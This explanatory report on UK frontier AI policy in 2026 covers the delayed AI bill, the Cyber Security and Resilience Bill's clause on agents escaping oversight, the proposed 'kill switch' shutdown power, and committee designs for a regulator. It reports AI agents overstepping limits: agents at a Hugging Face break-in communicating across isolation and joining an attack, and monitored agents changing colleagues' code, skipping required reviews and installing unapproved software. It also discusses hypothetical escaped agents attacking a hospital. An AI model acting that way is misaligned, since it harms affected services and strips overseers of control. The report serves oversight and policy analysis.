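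The copyright dispute took up ministers' time. According to Mondaq, AI and copyright dominated the last stages of the Data (Use and Access) Bill in 2025, when the Commons and Lords repeatedly sent the bill back to each other. Peers wanted developers to disclose which copyrighted works they had used in training. Kyle then decided to include copyright in the AI bill, which tied a fairly narrow safety proposal to one of the most bitter arguments in Parliament. The dispute is a good explanation for the delay in mid-2025, but it did not force ministers to wait, since they could have dealt with safety in a separate bill.

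A shortage of parliamentary time is a good explanation for the lack of a law in the winter of 2023 to 2024, when an election was approaching, but a poor one for Labour's first session, which lasted almost two years. In that time ministers passed the data bill and introduced the cyber security bill. In his speech, Narayan also took credit for banning the use of AI to create intimate images without consent and for announcing a social media ban for children under 16. The government controls most of the Commons timetable, so it could have found time for a short bill on frontier models if it had considered one urgent.

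The most consistently supported explanation is uncertainty about what to regulate, which appears under both Conservative and Labour governments. In 2024 ministers were waiting to legislate until they felt confident. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the government was still struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address. These questions are difficult because a law against AI-assisted hacking would need different tests and experts from a law against loss of control, and "frontier model" still has no legal definition.

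Uncertainty is a good reason to avoid detailed technical limits, but it does not justify imposing no duties at all. Parliament could require developers to tell AISI about their largest training runs, share test results and report serious incidents. Ministers would not need to know in advance which danger will prove the most serious, and the information would help them find out. The EU faced the same uncertainty and adopted general duties, with a compute threshold that the Commission can change.

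Changes of government and organisation probably added to the delay. The government responsible for the update due by the end of 2024 lost office before then, and Starmer left no finished bill to his successor, Andy Burnham. In July 2026 Burnham also disbanded the science and technology department, which had led the work on AI. *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* (Saran, 2026) reports that an urgent question about this in the Lords put pressure on ministers to clarify their plans. The reorganisation cannot explain the earlier delays, but it came at an awkward time, in the same weeks as the break-in at Hugging Face.

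### The Burnham government's position in the autumn of 2026

The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the Financial Times as saying that AI seemed "largely peripheral" to Burnham when he took office. He later admitted that he "had to be persuaded" to give the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, a seat in the Cabinet, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*.

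The government's 7 September update on AI listed no bill on frontier models. On 23 September, Narayan (2026) answered a letter from Byrne about the government's approach to regulation, writing that ministers were examining how existing institutions and rules needed to respond and were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". This wording allowed for a new law but did not make one more likely.

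Narayan went slightly further in his speech at Imperial College London on 12 October. "We will legislate wherever necessary," he said, adding that the government would not "look to law alone". He did not say what would make a law on frontier models necessary, so this principle is consistent with introducing a bill at once or never.

He supported his approach with a comparison from the Industrial Revolution. Parliament had passed laws to protect children in factories, but they achieved little until 1833, when the state appointed four inspectors to enforce them. Narayan concluded that governments need institutions with deep expertise as well as new laws. This is a fair point, and AISI is a good example of such an institution. But the comparison also supports the case for legislation, because it was the 1833 law that gave the inspectors the right to enter factories. AISI has no law to enforce,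 and its specialists may enter a laboratory only with the company's permission.

Narayan also argued that no country can deal with AI alone, partly because developers now openly release increasingly capable models. British law cannot easily stop someone from downloading a model that a foreign company has published. This is a stronger reason to seek an international agreement than to delay duties on companies that sell access to their models in Britain, since those companies have customers and often offices there.

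### What Burnham said about a British law

On 30 November Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, the group of Commons select committee chairs that questions the prime minister several times a year. He had just received AISI's letter about the growing risks, and hackers had recently attacked the Department for Work and Pensions, he believed with the help of AI tools. He told the MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

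In the transcript published by Byrne, Burnham set out four principles. People should keep control of AI at every level. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts, possibly working inside the laboratories, should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should benefit the public and be kept from people who would misuse it. He called the principles "the start of a conversation about global guardrails".

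The second and third principles closely resemble duties in the AI Act, and Parliament could make both British law. Burnham did not propose that in his exchange with Byrne, and 10 Downing Street did not mention a frontier AI bill in its account of the day. The only legislation it promised to pass was the cyber security bill.

A committee member asked whether the government would introduce a dedicated AI bill. Business Quarter reported on 2 December that Burnham "indicated" that common international principles should come before further national legislation. He also acknowledged that the cyber security bill does not fully deal with the wider challenges of AI. By this account, he neither committed to a domestic law nor ruled one out, and put off the decision until countries have made progress on an agreement. The magazine paraphrased his answer, so it is uncertain how firmly he took this position.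 Its opening sentence refers to agreement "before introducing dedicated domestic legislation", which could suggest that a bill will follow, but the rest of the article supports only the conclusion that legislation remains under consideration and has no timetable.

Ministers kept the same order of priorities that week. In an interview on 3 December, Narayan talked about using the G20 to set common principles and technical standards, according to ANI's *UK to Work With India on Developing International AI Safety Standards*.

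Burnham announced a new Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. It is a group of ministers who can take decisions on behalf of the whole government. The committee could settle disagreements between departments about how far regulation should go, which would remove one of the better-supported causes of the delay. It could also approve the drafting of a bill, but it cannot itself place duties on companies. 10 Downing Street has asked it both to unlock AI's opportunities and to manage the technology safely.

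The government has been more willing to spend money than to legislate. According to 10 Downing Street, the Budget provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The money may improve AISI's tests considerably, but it does not give AISI a right to access any model.

### How long a law might take

Burnham hopes to secure the Manchester Compact at the G20 summit in November 2027. He accepted that the world could not wait until then to act, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. He did not say whether earlier action might include a British law.

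Britain has a reasonable case for seeking agreement first. A developer that sells its models in 20 countries could follow one set of tests instead of 20, and Britain would avoid writing rules that it soon had to change. But the G20 works by consensus, so one objecting government could delay the agreement and, with it, the British bill. Trump's rejection of international guardrails makes such a delay a serious possibility.

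A frontier AI bill could take as long as the cyber security bill, which ministers announced in July 2024 and introduced 16 months later. More than 28 months after the announcement, it was still not law. At the same pace, a frontier AI bill announced straight after the summit would still not be law in March 2030. The next general election is due by August 2029, so the bill would lapse before it passed. Ministers could avoid this by consulting on a bill and drafting it while the international talks continue.

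## What does the UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill do about AI?

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill sets security rules for organisations that Britain depends on, such as hospitals, power companies and data centres. Its clause on AI agents, which the government proposed on 19 October 2026, lets the government gather information when an incident results from a loss of oversight or control of an agent. The clause is much narrower than the law Labour promised, because it applies after an incident and does not set general safety duties for developers of frontier models.

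### What the bill is for

The bill updates the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, the UK's rules on the cyber security of essential services. The government's *Summary of the Bill* describes the bill's purpose as protecting services people use every day, including electricity, water and the NHS.

It also extends the rules to new kinds of company. A minister listed several in the Lords on 14 July 2026, according to Hansard, the official record of debates. Large data centres will count as essential services. The rules will also cover companies that control large flows of electricity to smart appliances, and large and medium-sized *managed service providers*, which run IT support or cyber security for other organisations. A hacker who breaks into one of these providers may be able to reach all its customers.

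Organisations covered by the bill will have to report serious attacks within 24 hours and will face tougher penalties if they don't, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. These duties apply whether the attacker is a person or an AI agent. A hospital that fixes known software flaws and keeps patient records on a separate network is better protected against both. This protection may be the bill's most useful contribution to AI safety, although the work falls on the possible victims rather than on the companies that develop the models.

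### How AI entered the bill

Some people saw the first draft as a missed opportunity to set standards for AI, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. In written evidence to MPs in January, PauseAI UK (2026), a group that campaigns for a pause in frontier AI development, warned that the existing rules could miss new kinds of AI failure that affect few people. Under these rules, an incident's seriousness depends on how many users it affects, how long it lasts and how large an area it covers. If an AI system that schedules operations failed in a new way but delayed only 12 patients, the hospital might not have to report it, and another hospital using the same system would get no warning.

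The campaign group PauseAI UK wanted new kinds of AI failure to count towards an incident's seriousness, even when someone prevented the harm. It also wanted the authorities to pass technical details of AI incidents to AISI within 72 hours. Hansard's *Clause 15* (2026) records that Ben Spencer, a Conservative spokesman on technology, proposed the first change in committee on 5 February. His amendment used PauseAI UK's exact wording.

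The break-in at Hugging Face in July gave such proposals more urgency. Mondaq reports that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, exchanged 70,000 messages and files, and that 700 of them took part in the attack. It cites the incident as one of the reasons for Lord Tarassenko's three amendments on statutory powers for AISI. Baroness Kidron proposed an amendment, listed in the UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), to find out whether the bill's definition of a digital service included chatbots and the models behind them.

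The bill was a convenient place for these proposals because it was already before Parliament, had the government's support and dealt with unauthorised access to computers. There was no frontier AI bill to amend instead. But amendments have to be relevant to the bill, so a cyber security bill was unlikely to become a complete law on frontier models. Mondaq also reports that some in government did not want the bill to become an "omnibus" covering many subjects.

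On 12 October, the day of Narayan's speech at Imperial College London, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that the government would explore strengthening the bill to protect essential services from AI systems that evade human oversight. The government proposed its own clause a week later.

### The "kill switch" amendment

Alex Sobel proposed a much stronger power before the Commons finished with the bill in June. His amendment, which ControlAI worked on with him, would have let the Secretary of State order the shutdown of a data centre or an AI system in an emergency. The explanatory statement in the UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) calls these "last-resort powers" for an emergency that could cause "large-scale harm".

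Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* explains how the power would work. The minister could use it only if an AI system posed a "catastrophic risk" to people's lives, essential services or national security. The minister would give the data centre's operator as much notice as possible, and the operator could challenge the decision in the High Court. The operator would have to reduce the risk and set up monitoring before restarting. Operators would also have to install shutdown equipment in advance and hold regular emergency exercises.

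Eleven MPs supported the amendment, including John McDonnell on the left of Labour and the Conservatives George Freeman and Desmond Swayne. According to ControlAI, Sobel told The Telegraph that superintelligent AI beyond human control "could rival a nuclear strike" in the harm it caused. The amendment also lists attacks by hostile states and criminals using AI among the dangers, and a minister might need to stop such an attack long before anyone built superintelligence.

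The requirement to prepare is a strong point because, in an emergency, officials could waste hours finding out which machines run a dangerous system and how to isolate them. PauseAI UK had identified the same gap in January, but it also asked for backup systems. If a hospital has no other way to reach its records, its managers have a reason to keep a compromised system running, and a minister would have a similar reason not to order the shutdown.

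A more serious limitation is that the dangerous system may be running on computers abroad. Andrea Miotti, the head of ControlAI, gave two uses for the power, both against systems in Britain: stopping attacks launched from British data centres and stopping the development of superintelligence. If an agent on American servers attacked a British hospital, closing the data centre that stored the hospital's records might harm the hospital more than it hindered the agent.

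The Commons passed the bill on 16 June without the power. Proposals that lacked government support did badly that day. For example, MPs voted 255 to 77 against requiring a strategy on the risks of relying on foreign technology, according to a summary on MP Valerie Vaz's website.

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, then proposed a similar power in the Lords, calling it a "vital safety net" (ITPro, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). The Lords held the bill's committee stage in Grand Committee, where members do not vote and a single objection can block an amendment, so the government's opposition was enough to stop it. There appears to have been no vote on the power at a later stage.

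Ministers probably rejected the kill switch partly because they preferred a more limited power. On 4 September, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that ministers were exploring ways to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. Cutting off access to one model would do less damage than closing a building that also serves banks and hospitals. But the government has not put such a power into the bill's AI clause, which leaves open how it would stop a dangerous system in an emergency.

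### The government's clause

According to Miller, the clause covers incidents that result from a "loss of oversight or control" of an agent. After such an incident, the government can gather information about what happened. The purpose, according to Telecompaper, is to understand how AI-related cyber incidents occur and prevent them from happening again.

The clause would apply only to an incident caused by a loss of oversight or control. If a criminal tells an agent to attack a water company and the agent obeys, the company has suffered a serious attack, but the criminal never lost control of the agent. The clause would probably not apply, although the bill's ordinary reporting duty would.

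Miller objects that "you can't lose oversight you never had". Many businesses let agents work without checking what they do, so it may be hard to say when oversight was lost. His firm, HelmGuard, monitored its agents and found that they had changed colleagues' code, skipped required reviews and installed unapproved software. This happened 50 to 100 steps into a task, where a person would be unlikely to notice. HelmGuard works in AI security and stands to gain if businesses monitor their agents more closely, but Miller's point about the wording is good. Read literally, the clause could treat a careless company more leniently than one that had supervised its agent until something failed.

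The government could deal with this in the secondary legislation it plans. Those rules will probably have to settle what counts as adequate oversight, how quickly an organisation must respond and whether a developer must respond as well as the victim. These details matter because the trigger is still unclear, even to the people responsible for it. When the Labour MP Chi Onwurah asked the minister in the Commons for an example of an incident the clause would cover, he said he might have to write to her.

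The government has also limited which countries can receive information under the bill. Telecompaper lists the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). Britain could therefore share what it learned with the American authorities, who are the most likely to be dealing with the same developer.

### An escaped agent and a British hospital

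Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent in California. The agent escapes and breaks into the servers of a hospital in Sheffield. The hospital loses access to its patient records for nine hours and cancels 400 appointments.

The hospital would have to report the attack within 24 hours because of its effect on patients, even if it did not know that an AI agent was responsible. Once investigators traced the attack to California, the clause should also apply, because the developer's loss of control over its agent caused the disruption. The quoted phrase does not require the hospital itself to have lost control.

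The government could then ask the hospital for records of what the agent did on its network. Those records would show how the agent got in, but only the developer would know how the agent escaped from the test and whether the developer had ignored earlier warnings. A developer that had signed the EU's Code of Practice would have to report a serious cybersecurity breach of this kind within five days of learning that its model was involved. The British bill instead puts the clearest reporting duty on the hospital.

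Suppose the hospital's security team blocks the agent before it reaches any records, and every appointment goes ahead. Miller says that under the bill organisations report a near miss like this "voluntarily, if at all". The government also could not use the clause to demand information, because there was no incident. If the agent had copied some records before the team stopped it, the hospital might still have to report a data breach or an ordinary cyber incident, even though no service was disrupted.

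If near misses are left out, compulsory reports will omit more attacks as defenders stop more of them. Suppose 50 AI agents escaped in a year and tried to break into British hospital networks, and security teams stopped 48. The reports would cover only two of the attempts, and officials might not discover that the other 48 agents had escaped through the same flaw in the same company's tests.

Requiring a report of every failed intrusion would burden large organisations, because they block automated attacks all the time and often can't tell who or what was behind them. Spencer's proposed amendment would have limited this burden by covering only new kinds of failure. It would work best for AI systems that a hospital runs itself, since the hospital has their records. A duty on the developer would be more useful for an agent that escapes from a laboratory. The Cabinet Office promised in October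 to look at how organisations could identify and report near misses, so ministers accept that there is a gap.

### How far the clause reaches

Smith (2026) read the clause much more broadly in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an article on the website UnHerd. She wrote that the government would be able to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, make developers test their models and sanction those that refused. Her argument relies on the bill's rules for *critical suppliers*, companies that essential services depend on. If an energy company used an AI model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier and come under the bill.

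The trigger quoted by Miller supports a narrower reading, in which ministers can gather information about an incident caused by a loss of control but have no general right to inspect AI companies. The clause gives them no grounds to question a developer whose agents have caused no such incident, however dangerous its latest model may be. The government's stated aim in October, to protect essential services, also fits this reading, and its announcement did not mention a new system for supervising developers.

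Smith's argument about suppliers is plausible but does not fully support her conclusion. PauseAI UK complained in January that the bill would let the authorities designate critical suppliers without giving those suppliers any basic duties. Unless later rules added such duties, designation would not oblige a developer to test its models. The supplier route also fits the Sheffield case badly, because the hospital had never used the Californian company's model. The company was the source of the attack, not a supplier to the hospital.

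The clause is therefore best understood as a power to investigate certain incidents, which may also reach some foreign developers whose models British essential services use. Smith's criticism of the process is stronger. The government added the clause at the last stage where members could make substantial changes, and left important details to rules that Parliament can rarely amend. If those rules let officials demand tests from any developer whose model an essential service uses, the clause could be much closer to what she describes.

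She also warns that regulation could lead companies to release models later in Britain. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. British companies need good models to find flaws in their software, so delays weaken their security. But developers were delaying releases before this clause existed, and a duty to answer questions after an incident gives them little reason to hold back a new model.

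### The bill's stage in early December 2026

The Lords added the AI clause after the Commons had passed the bill, so the bill had to return to MPs. They debated it in November during consideration of Lords amendments, the stage when the two Houses settle the final wording. In early December the bill was at the end of its passage through Parliament but was not yet law, and ITPro still described it as "upcoming".

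The two Houses must resolve any remaining disagreement before the bill can receive Royal Assent. The government will then have to consult industry and write the secondary legislation for the AI clause. A hospital attacked by an escaped AI agent in the first weeks of 2027 would therefore probably have to rely on the existing rules.

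## What would a UK law and regulator for frontier models look like?

Two parliamentary committees called for a law on AI in the autumn of 2026, and both want a new regulator that could keep a dangerous model off the British market. The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which Liam Byrne chairs, focused on the riskiest systems and their developers. The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants one law for AI in every part of the economy. The committees' proposals, Lord Holmes's earlier bill and several expert designs differ on how much the law should cover, who should enforce it and whether a company should need permission to release a model.

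### Ten gaps in British safeguards

In the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, MPs from three parties concluded that frontier AI is advancing faster than people's ability to manage its risks. They identified ten gaps in the UK's safeguards:

1. no definition of unacceptable harm or acceptable risk
2. no legal power to obtain access to models
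3. no independent verification of developers' safety claims
4. too few controls on training, testing and use inside the developer's own company
5. no mandatory safety assessment before release
6. no mandatory reporting of incidents and near misses
7. no power to restrict or halt an unsafe model
8. too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse
9. inadequate rules on liability and compensation
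10. too little protection for whistleblowers

According to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, developers told the MPs that they would not release unsafe models. But the hearings showed that each company applies its own safety threshold and judges whether its models meet that threshold. Former employees described commercial pressures, restrictive contracts and financial disincentives that can stop staff from raising concerns.

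For dangerous capabilities, the most important gaps are in the rules on internal controls, stopping powers and irreversible releases. Internal controls matter because a model can do harm before anyone sells it, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. The committee wants safeguards during development and a regulator that could pause high-risk training and tests. But the regulator would have to know about the danger first, and OpenAI took more than a week to connect its agents with the break-in, so an order to pause would have come too late. A rule requiring the company to test its barriers before giving agents a hacking task would have been more likely to prevent the break-in.

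The committee's regulator could also delay or prohibit a release, and suspend a service whose risks nobody can control. It could use these powers earlier than the "kill switch" that Alex Sobel proposed, which was for emergencies only. But someone would first have to define acceptable risk. If a model finds a way into hospital software in 8 of 50 tests, the regulator must know whether 8 is too many before it can defend a delay in court.

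Irreversible release is mainly a problem with open-weight models, which nobody can recall once people have downloaded them. The committee is particularly concerned about the growing number from Chinese developers, which are easy to adopt and hard to control. A British regulator could stop a British firm from publishing such a model, but it could not remove a Chinese one from the internet. Better security in hospitals and power companies will probably do more to protect against foreign open-weight models than a British rule about release.

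### The Commons committee's proposed law

The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. The Society for Computers & Law explains that ministers would decide which risks society should accept, because they answer to Parliament. AISI would supply the technical evidence, and the new regulator would enforce the limits.

Developers of "designated high-risk systems" would have to back up their safety claims and give independent evaluators meaningful access. They would have to reassess a system if its capabilities, safeguards or use changed materially. They would also have to report near misses, which the AI clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill appears to leave out. The word "designated" leaves the choice of systems to a later decision. Officials could designate systems by training compute, test results or both, but both measures have difficulties.

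The committee also recommends a general duty on developers to prevent harm. British health and safety law similarly requires employers to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, even if no regulation mentions the particular hazard. A general duty could cover dangers that Parliament had not foreseen, such as AI agents cooperating to get around a barrier. But a developer may not know whether it has done enough until a court decides, so the regulator would need to publish guidance.

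### The human rights committee's broader law

*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published by the Joint Committee on Human Rights on 14 September, starts from harms that are already happening. The committee of MPs and peers heard about sexualised deepfakes of women and girls, software that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and Minority Ethnic people, and systems that flag workers for discipline without good cause. It argues that whoever can best prevent a harm should be responsible for it. At present, large developers can pass liability to the businesses that use their systems, even though those businesses often know less about the risks.

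Its AI bill would sort systems into levels of risk. A shopping assistant would face light requirements, while a system with a high risk of harming human rights would need approval before anyone could provide or use it. Companies throughout the supply chain would have to exercise *due diligence*, which means looking for serious risks and acting on them. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the committee suggested the EU's AI Act as a starting point for these duties. Parliament would put broad principles in the UK Act and leave the detail to codes of practice, which are quicker to update.

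The committee would also ban the development of very powerful systems, such as superintelligence, that risk causing widespread and very serious harm, including by evading human control. A public consultation would settle the exact list of prohibitions. The committee's press summary, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), mentions bans on subliminal techniques and the misuse of biometric data but not the one on very powerful systems. Alex Sobel, who chairs the committee, also introduced the separate bill to ban superintelligence, though Rijo notes that Lord Alton chaired the meeting at which members agreed the report.

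### Lord Holmes's bill and the expert designs

Lord Holmes's bill of 2025 would have created an AI Authority to coordinate existing regulators and look for gaps between them. It would also have put the 2023 white paper's principles into law. Every business that develops, deploys or uses AI would have needed a responsible officer, and companies that train models would have had to record the data and copyrighted works they used. In a Lords debate on 4 June 2026, after the bill had lapsed, a peer again called for statutory principles, responsible officers and labelling, according to Parallel Parliament (2026).

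The bill would have done little about dangerous capabilities. It would not have let the Authority stop the release of a model that can hack into hospitals' computer systems. Read literally, it would also have required a hairdresser who uses a chatbot to answer customers to appoint an AI officer.

The expert designs are closer to the Commons committee's plan. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* supports a narrow AI safety bill as a first step and recommends that AISI be an independent technical body without regulatory powers. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), by Oliver Ritchie and colleagues, proposes a flexible regulator for the most advanced AI development that would enforce principles rather than detailed rules. For example, a principle might require a developer to keep its agents contained during tests but let it decide how.

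| | Commons committee | Human rights committee | Lord Holmes's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of designated high-risk systems | Companies throughout the supply chain, with heavier duties for higher risks | Any business that develops, deploys or uses AI |
| Duties before release | Safety assessment with independent scrutiny | Due diligence, and prior approval for high-risk systems | General principle of thorough testing; no approval |
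| Powers over a model | Require verification; pause training or tests; delay, prohibit or suspend | Test before release; refuse approval; withdraw from the market | Audits by accredited outsiders; no power to prohibit |
| Regulator | New body, separate from AISI | Single new body for all AI | AI Authority that coordinates existing regulators |
| Penalties | Restriction or suspension; criminal offences for harmful misuse | Sanctions imposed by the regulator | Offences and fines that ministers could create later |
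| Legal status | Recommendation | Recommendation | Lapsed after first reading |

These plans would treat the Leeds company's model very differently. The model can break into poorly defended networks but is otherwise mediocre. The Commons committee's law would apply if officials designated systems with that ability. The human rights committee's law would require approval if the regulator thought the model seriously threatened, for example, the privacy of hospital patients. Under Lord Holmes's bill, the company could release the model if it appointed an officer and accepted an audit.

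### Existing promises or new duties

In 2024 Peter Kyle planned to make the companies' voluntary commitments legally binding. This would be quick, because the companies have already written safety frameworks and hired people to apply them. The companies would also find it hard to object to a law that only required them to do what they had already promised.

A law that held companies to their existing promises would be toughest on those that had promised most. A developer that had promised outside testing of every model would have much more to do than one that had promised only to publish a summary of its own tests. Either could weaken its commitments before the law took effect, and a new company that had never promised anything would have no duties. Parliament would therefore have to set a common minimum, which would mean writing new duties.

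The Commons committee goes beyond a minimum by asking ministers to set the limits of acceptable risk. Elected politicians have a better claim than companies to set those limits, but as of October ministers had not agreed which risks to address. Parliament could start with duties some companies already accept voluntarily, such as giving testers access and publishing a safety framework, and add the limits later.

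### Should AISI become the regulator?

Lord Tarassenko's amendments to the cyber security bill would have given AISI statutory powers. The case for this is mostly practical, since AISI already has the specialists and knows the leading developers. A new regulator would have to recruit from the same small group of experts and might take many of them from AISI.

The Tony Blair Institute opposes making AISI a regulator, and the Commons committee also wants to keep AISI's role separate from regulation. Developers could be less candid with a regulator than they are in voluntary testing. AISI also helps developers improve their safeguards, so as a regulator it might have to judge its own advice. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, adds that AISI keeps Britain in touch with the United States and China as they develop more powerful agents. Some of those contacts might be harder to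 maintain if AISI could punish American and Chinese companies.

These are good reasons not to give AISI the power to punish, but weaker reasons to deny it a right to information. Britain already separates these powers in aviation. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch can compel people to give evidence about a crash, but its job is to find the cause rather than assign blame, and the Civil Aviation Authority regulates the airlines. AISI could likewise have a legal right to test models and see incident records, while the new regulator decided whether to restrict a model.

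To keep companies candid, an Australian parliamentary committee recommended that regulators should not be able to base penalties on certain information that companies must disclose, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). Regulators could still penalise what they found through independent investigations. The Australian government had announced in November that it would create an AI safety regulator and require developers to allow independent evaluation, so Britain may soon be able to see how this works in practice.

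Dividing the work between AISI and a regulator would slow the response to an emergency. If AISI found on a Friday that a model due out on Monday could disable a water company's controls, it would have to persuade the regulator to act over the weekend. Parliament could reduce the delay by requiring AISI to share urgent findings at once and letting the regulator impose a short pause before completing its own assessment.

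### A narrow law or a broad AI act

A narrow law covering a few developers would be quicker to draft, leave most businesses alone and attract fewer disputes. Kyle's decision to add copyright to his AI bill helped delay it, and a law covering policing, recruitment and biometric data would bring many more interest groups into the debate.

Critics of a narrow law say it would ignore much of the harm people experience now. One witness, in evidence published by the UK Parliament, complained that the government had described its promised bill as being about "tomorrow's models, not today's", and expected the bill to do little about recent systems such as ChatGPT. For example, a law about models that might help to build weapons would not help a worker whom faulty software has flagged for discipline.

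Evidence from regulators suggests that they need money more than new powers to deal with many of these harms. Regulators told the human rights committee on 4 February 2026 that the Equality Act already largely covers discrimination by AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. The budget of the Equality and Human Rights Commission has stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, which its chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, described as equivalent to a 35% cut. The Information Commissioner's Office likewise told the committee that privacy problems were not "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*.

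The regulators also opposed a single "super-regulator" and preferred a body to coordinate their work. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), three lawyers at the firm Brabners, warn in *AI & Human Rights* that a single regulator might not understand AI in both healthcare and legal services, and might impose the same approach on each.

These regulators have an interest in protecting their own budgets and responsibilities, but they acknowledged to the committee that their powers apply only when someone uses AI and that they cannot refuse approval for a new product. Extra funding would therefore not let the equality commission stop an agent from escaping a laboratory. A narrow law would fill that gap, while better funding would help existing regulators with discrimination and privacy. The human rights committee's problem of developers passing liability to their customers would need separate legislation.

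### Approval before release or checks afterwards

At the February hearing, the Labour peer Baroness Chakrabarti compared AI with medicines. She said drug companies create jobs and do enormous good, but no developed country would do without a medicines regulator. The comparison supports prior approval, because a company normally has to show that a new medicine is acceptably safe and effective before selling it.

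AI models differ from medicines in ways that make approval harder. A pill keeps the same ingredients after approval but, as Ludlam and colleagues point out, developers keep updating their software. If a company issued an update every two weeks and each approval took four weeks, it would always be waiting for at least one decision. The Commons committee's plan deals with this by requiring a new assessment only after a material change. Testing is a harder problem. Medical trials follow established methods, but no test can prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability, so official approval could give customers too much confidence.

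The case for requiring approval before release is much stronger when nobody can reverse the release. Suppose a month's delay costs Britain £20 million in lost benefits, a model has a 1% chance of enabling a major attack, and a regulator would detect the danger half the time. If the company can withdraw the model after the first attack, limiting the damage to £1 billion, the regulator's check prevents an average loss of 0.01 × 0.5 × £1 billion = £5 million, which is less than the delay costs. If the model is open-weight and repeated attacks bring the damage to £10 billion, the same check prevents an average loss of £50 million and is worth the delay.

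Nobody can estimate these figures well for a real model, but the example helps explain why a law might treat the two kinds of release differently. The law could require approval before a developer publishes the parameters of a highly capable model. It could require a safety assessment some weeks before the release of a model that stays on the developer's own servers, and let the regulator object. The Commons committee's powers to delay or prohibit deployment would allow the second arrangement, which is closer to the EU's approach.

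### Objections about growth and cost

Some technology companies fear that excessive regulation would stifle innovation. The Commons committee replies that businesses and consumers will adopt AI faster if they trust it. Kanishka Narayan accepted that trust matters when he told a committee in February 2026 that Britain would benefit only if "people adopt it with trust", according to a UK Parliament transcript.

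The committee's main figures come from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that studies economic policy. The OECD estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth. The committee converts this into up to £38 billion of extra output each year and an economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. Both amounts are based on the top of the OECD's range, and the same calculation at the bottom gives roughly £12 billion a year and £120 billion after ten years.

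These estimates are of the benefits of AI, not of regulating it. To show that a law would pay for itself, the committee would need evidence of how many businesses avoid AI because they distrust it and would adopt it if the law changed. Some may be waiting for lower prices or better software instead. The committee also hopes that Britain could export *AI assurance*, meaning independent testing and auditing. Regulation would help here more directly, because compulsory evaluation would create customers for British testing firms, although only foreign demand would make assurance an export industry.

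Leading developers no longer all oppose regulation. OpenAI supports mandatory safety rules for the largest companies, with independent assessments and criteria for when development should slow or stop, according to TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK*. In November, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, set out principles for legislation that include testing, audits and independent evaluators, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

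TechRadar points out that such rules can also suit rich companies, because they can afford to comply. A €2 million evaluation would cost a company with a turnover of €20 billion 0.01% of its revenue, but it would cost the Leeds company almost 7% of its €30 million. Exempting small firms would remove this burden, but it would also exempt a small firm with a dangerous model. AISI could instead test small firms' models free of charge.

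### How the government has responded

MyJoyOnline's *UK lawmakers demand new law to address AI threat to human rights* reports that when the human rights committee published its report in September, a government spokesperson acknowledged that AI brings risks as well as opportunities and pointed to AISI's resources. The formal reply came on 20 November, six days late, and emphasised the role of existing specialist regulators. This reply answers the committee's complaint about fragmented regulation better than its complaint about developers, because those regulators cannot test a model before release or block it.

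The government does not appear to have replied yet to the Commons committee. By the usual two-month convention, its reply is due around 18 January 2027. The government and the committee will probably disagree about timing. The committee warned on 18 November that pursuing an international agreement must not delay safeguards at home, but Andy Burnham indicated on 30 November that international principles should come first.

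The two timetables could still fit together. AISI will publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami, and a British bill could refer to those standards instead of setting out its own. The committee has asked ministers to publish their negotiating objectives for the G20 within three months of its report, by mid-February. If the current parliamentary session lasts about a year, the next one will begin in spring 2027, and ministers could introduce a bill several months before the Manchester summit on 27 and 28 November.

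## How would the bill to ban superintelligence work?

The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill would make it a crime to develop, deploy or operate superintelligence in the UK, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. It would also restrict the precursors to superintelligence and require the government to seek a worldwide ban. The bill would prohibit a class of system before anyone has built one, whereas the Commons committee's proposed regulator would judge powerful models one at a time.

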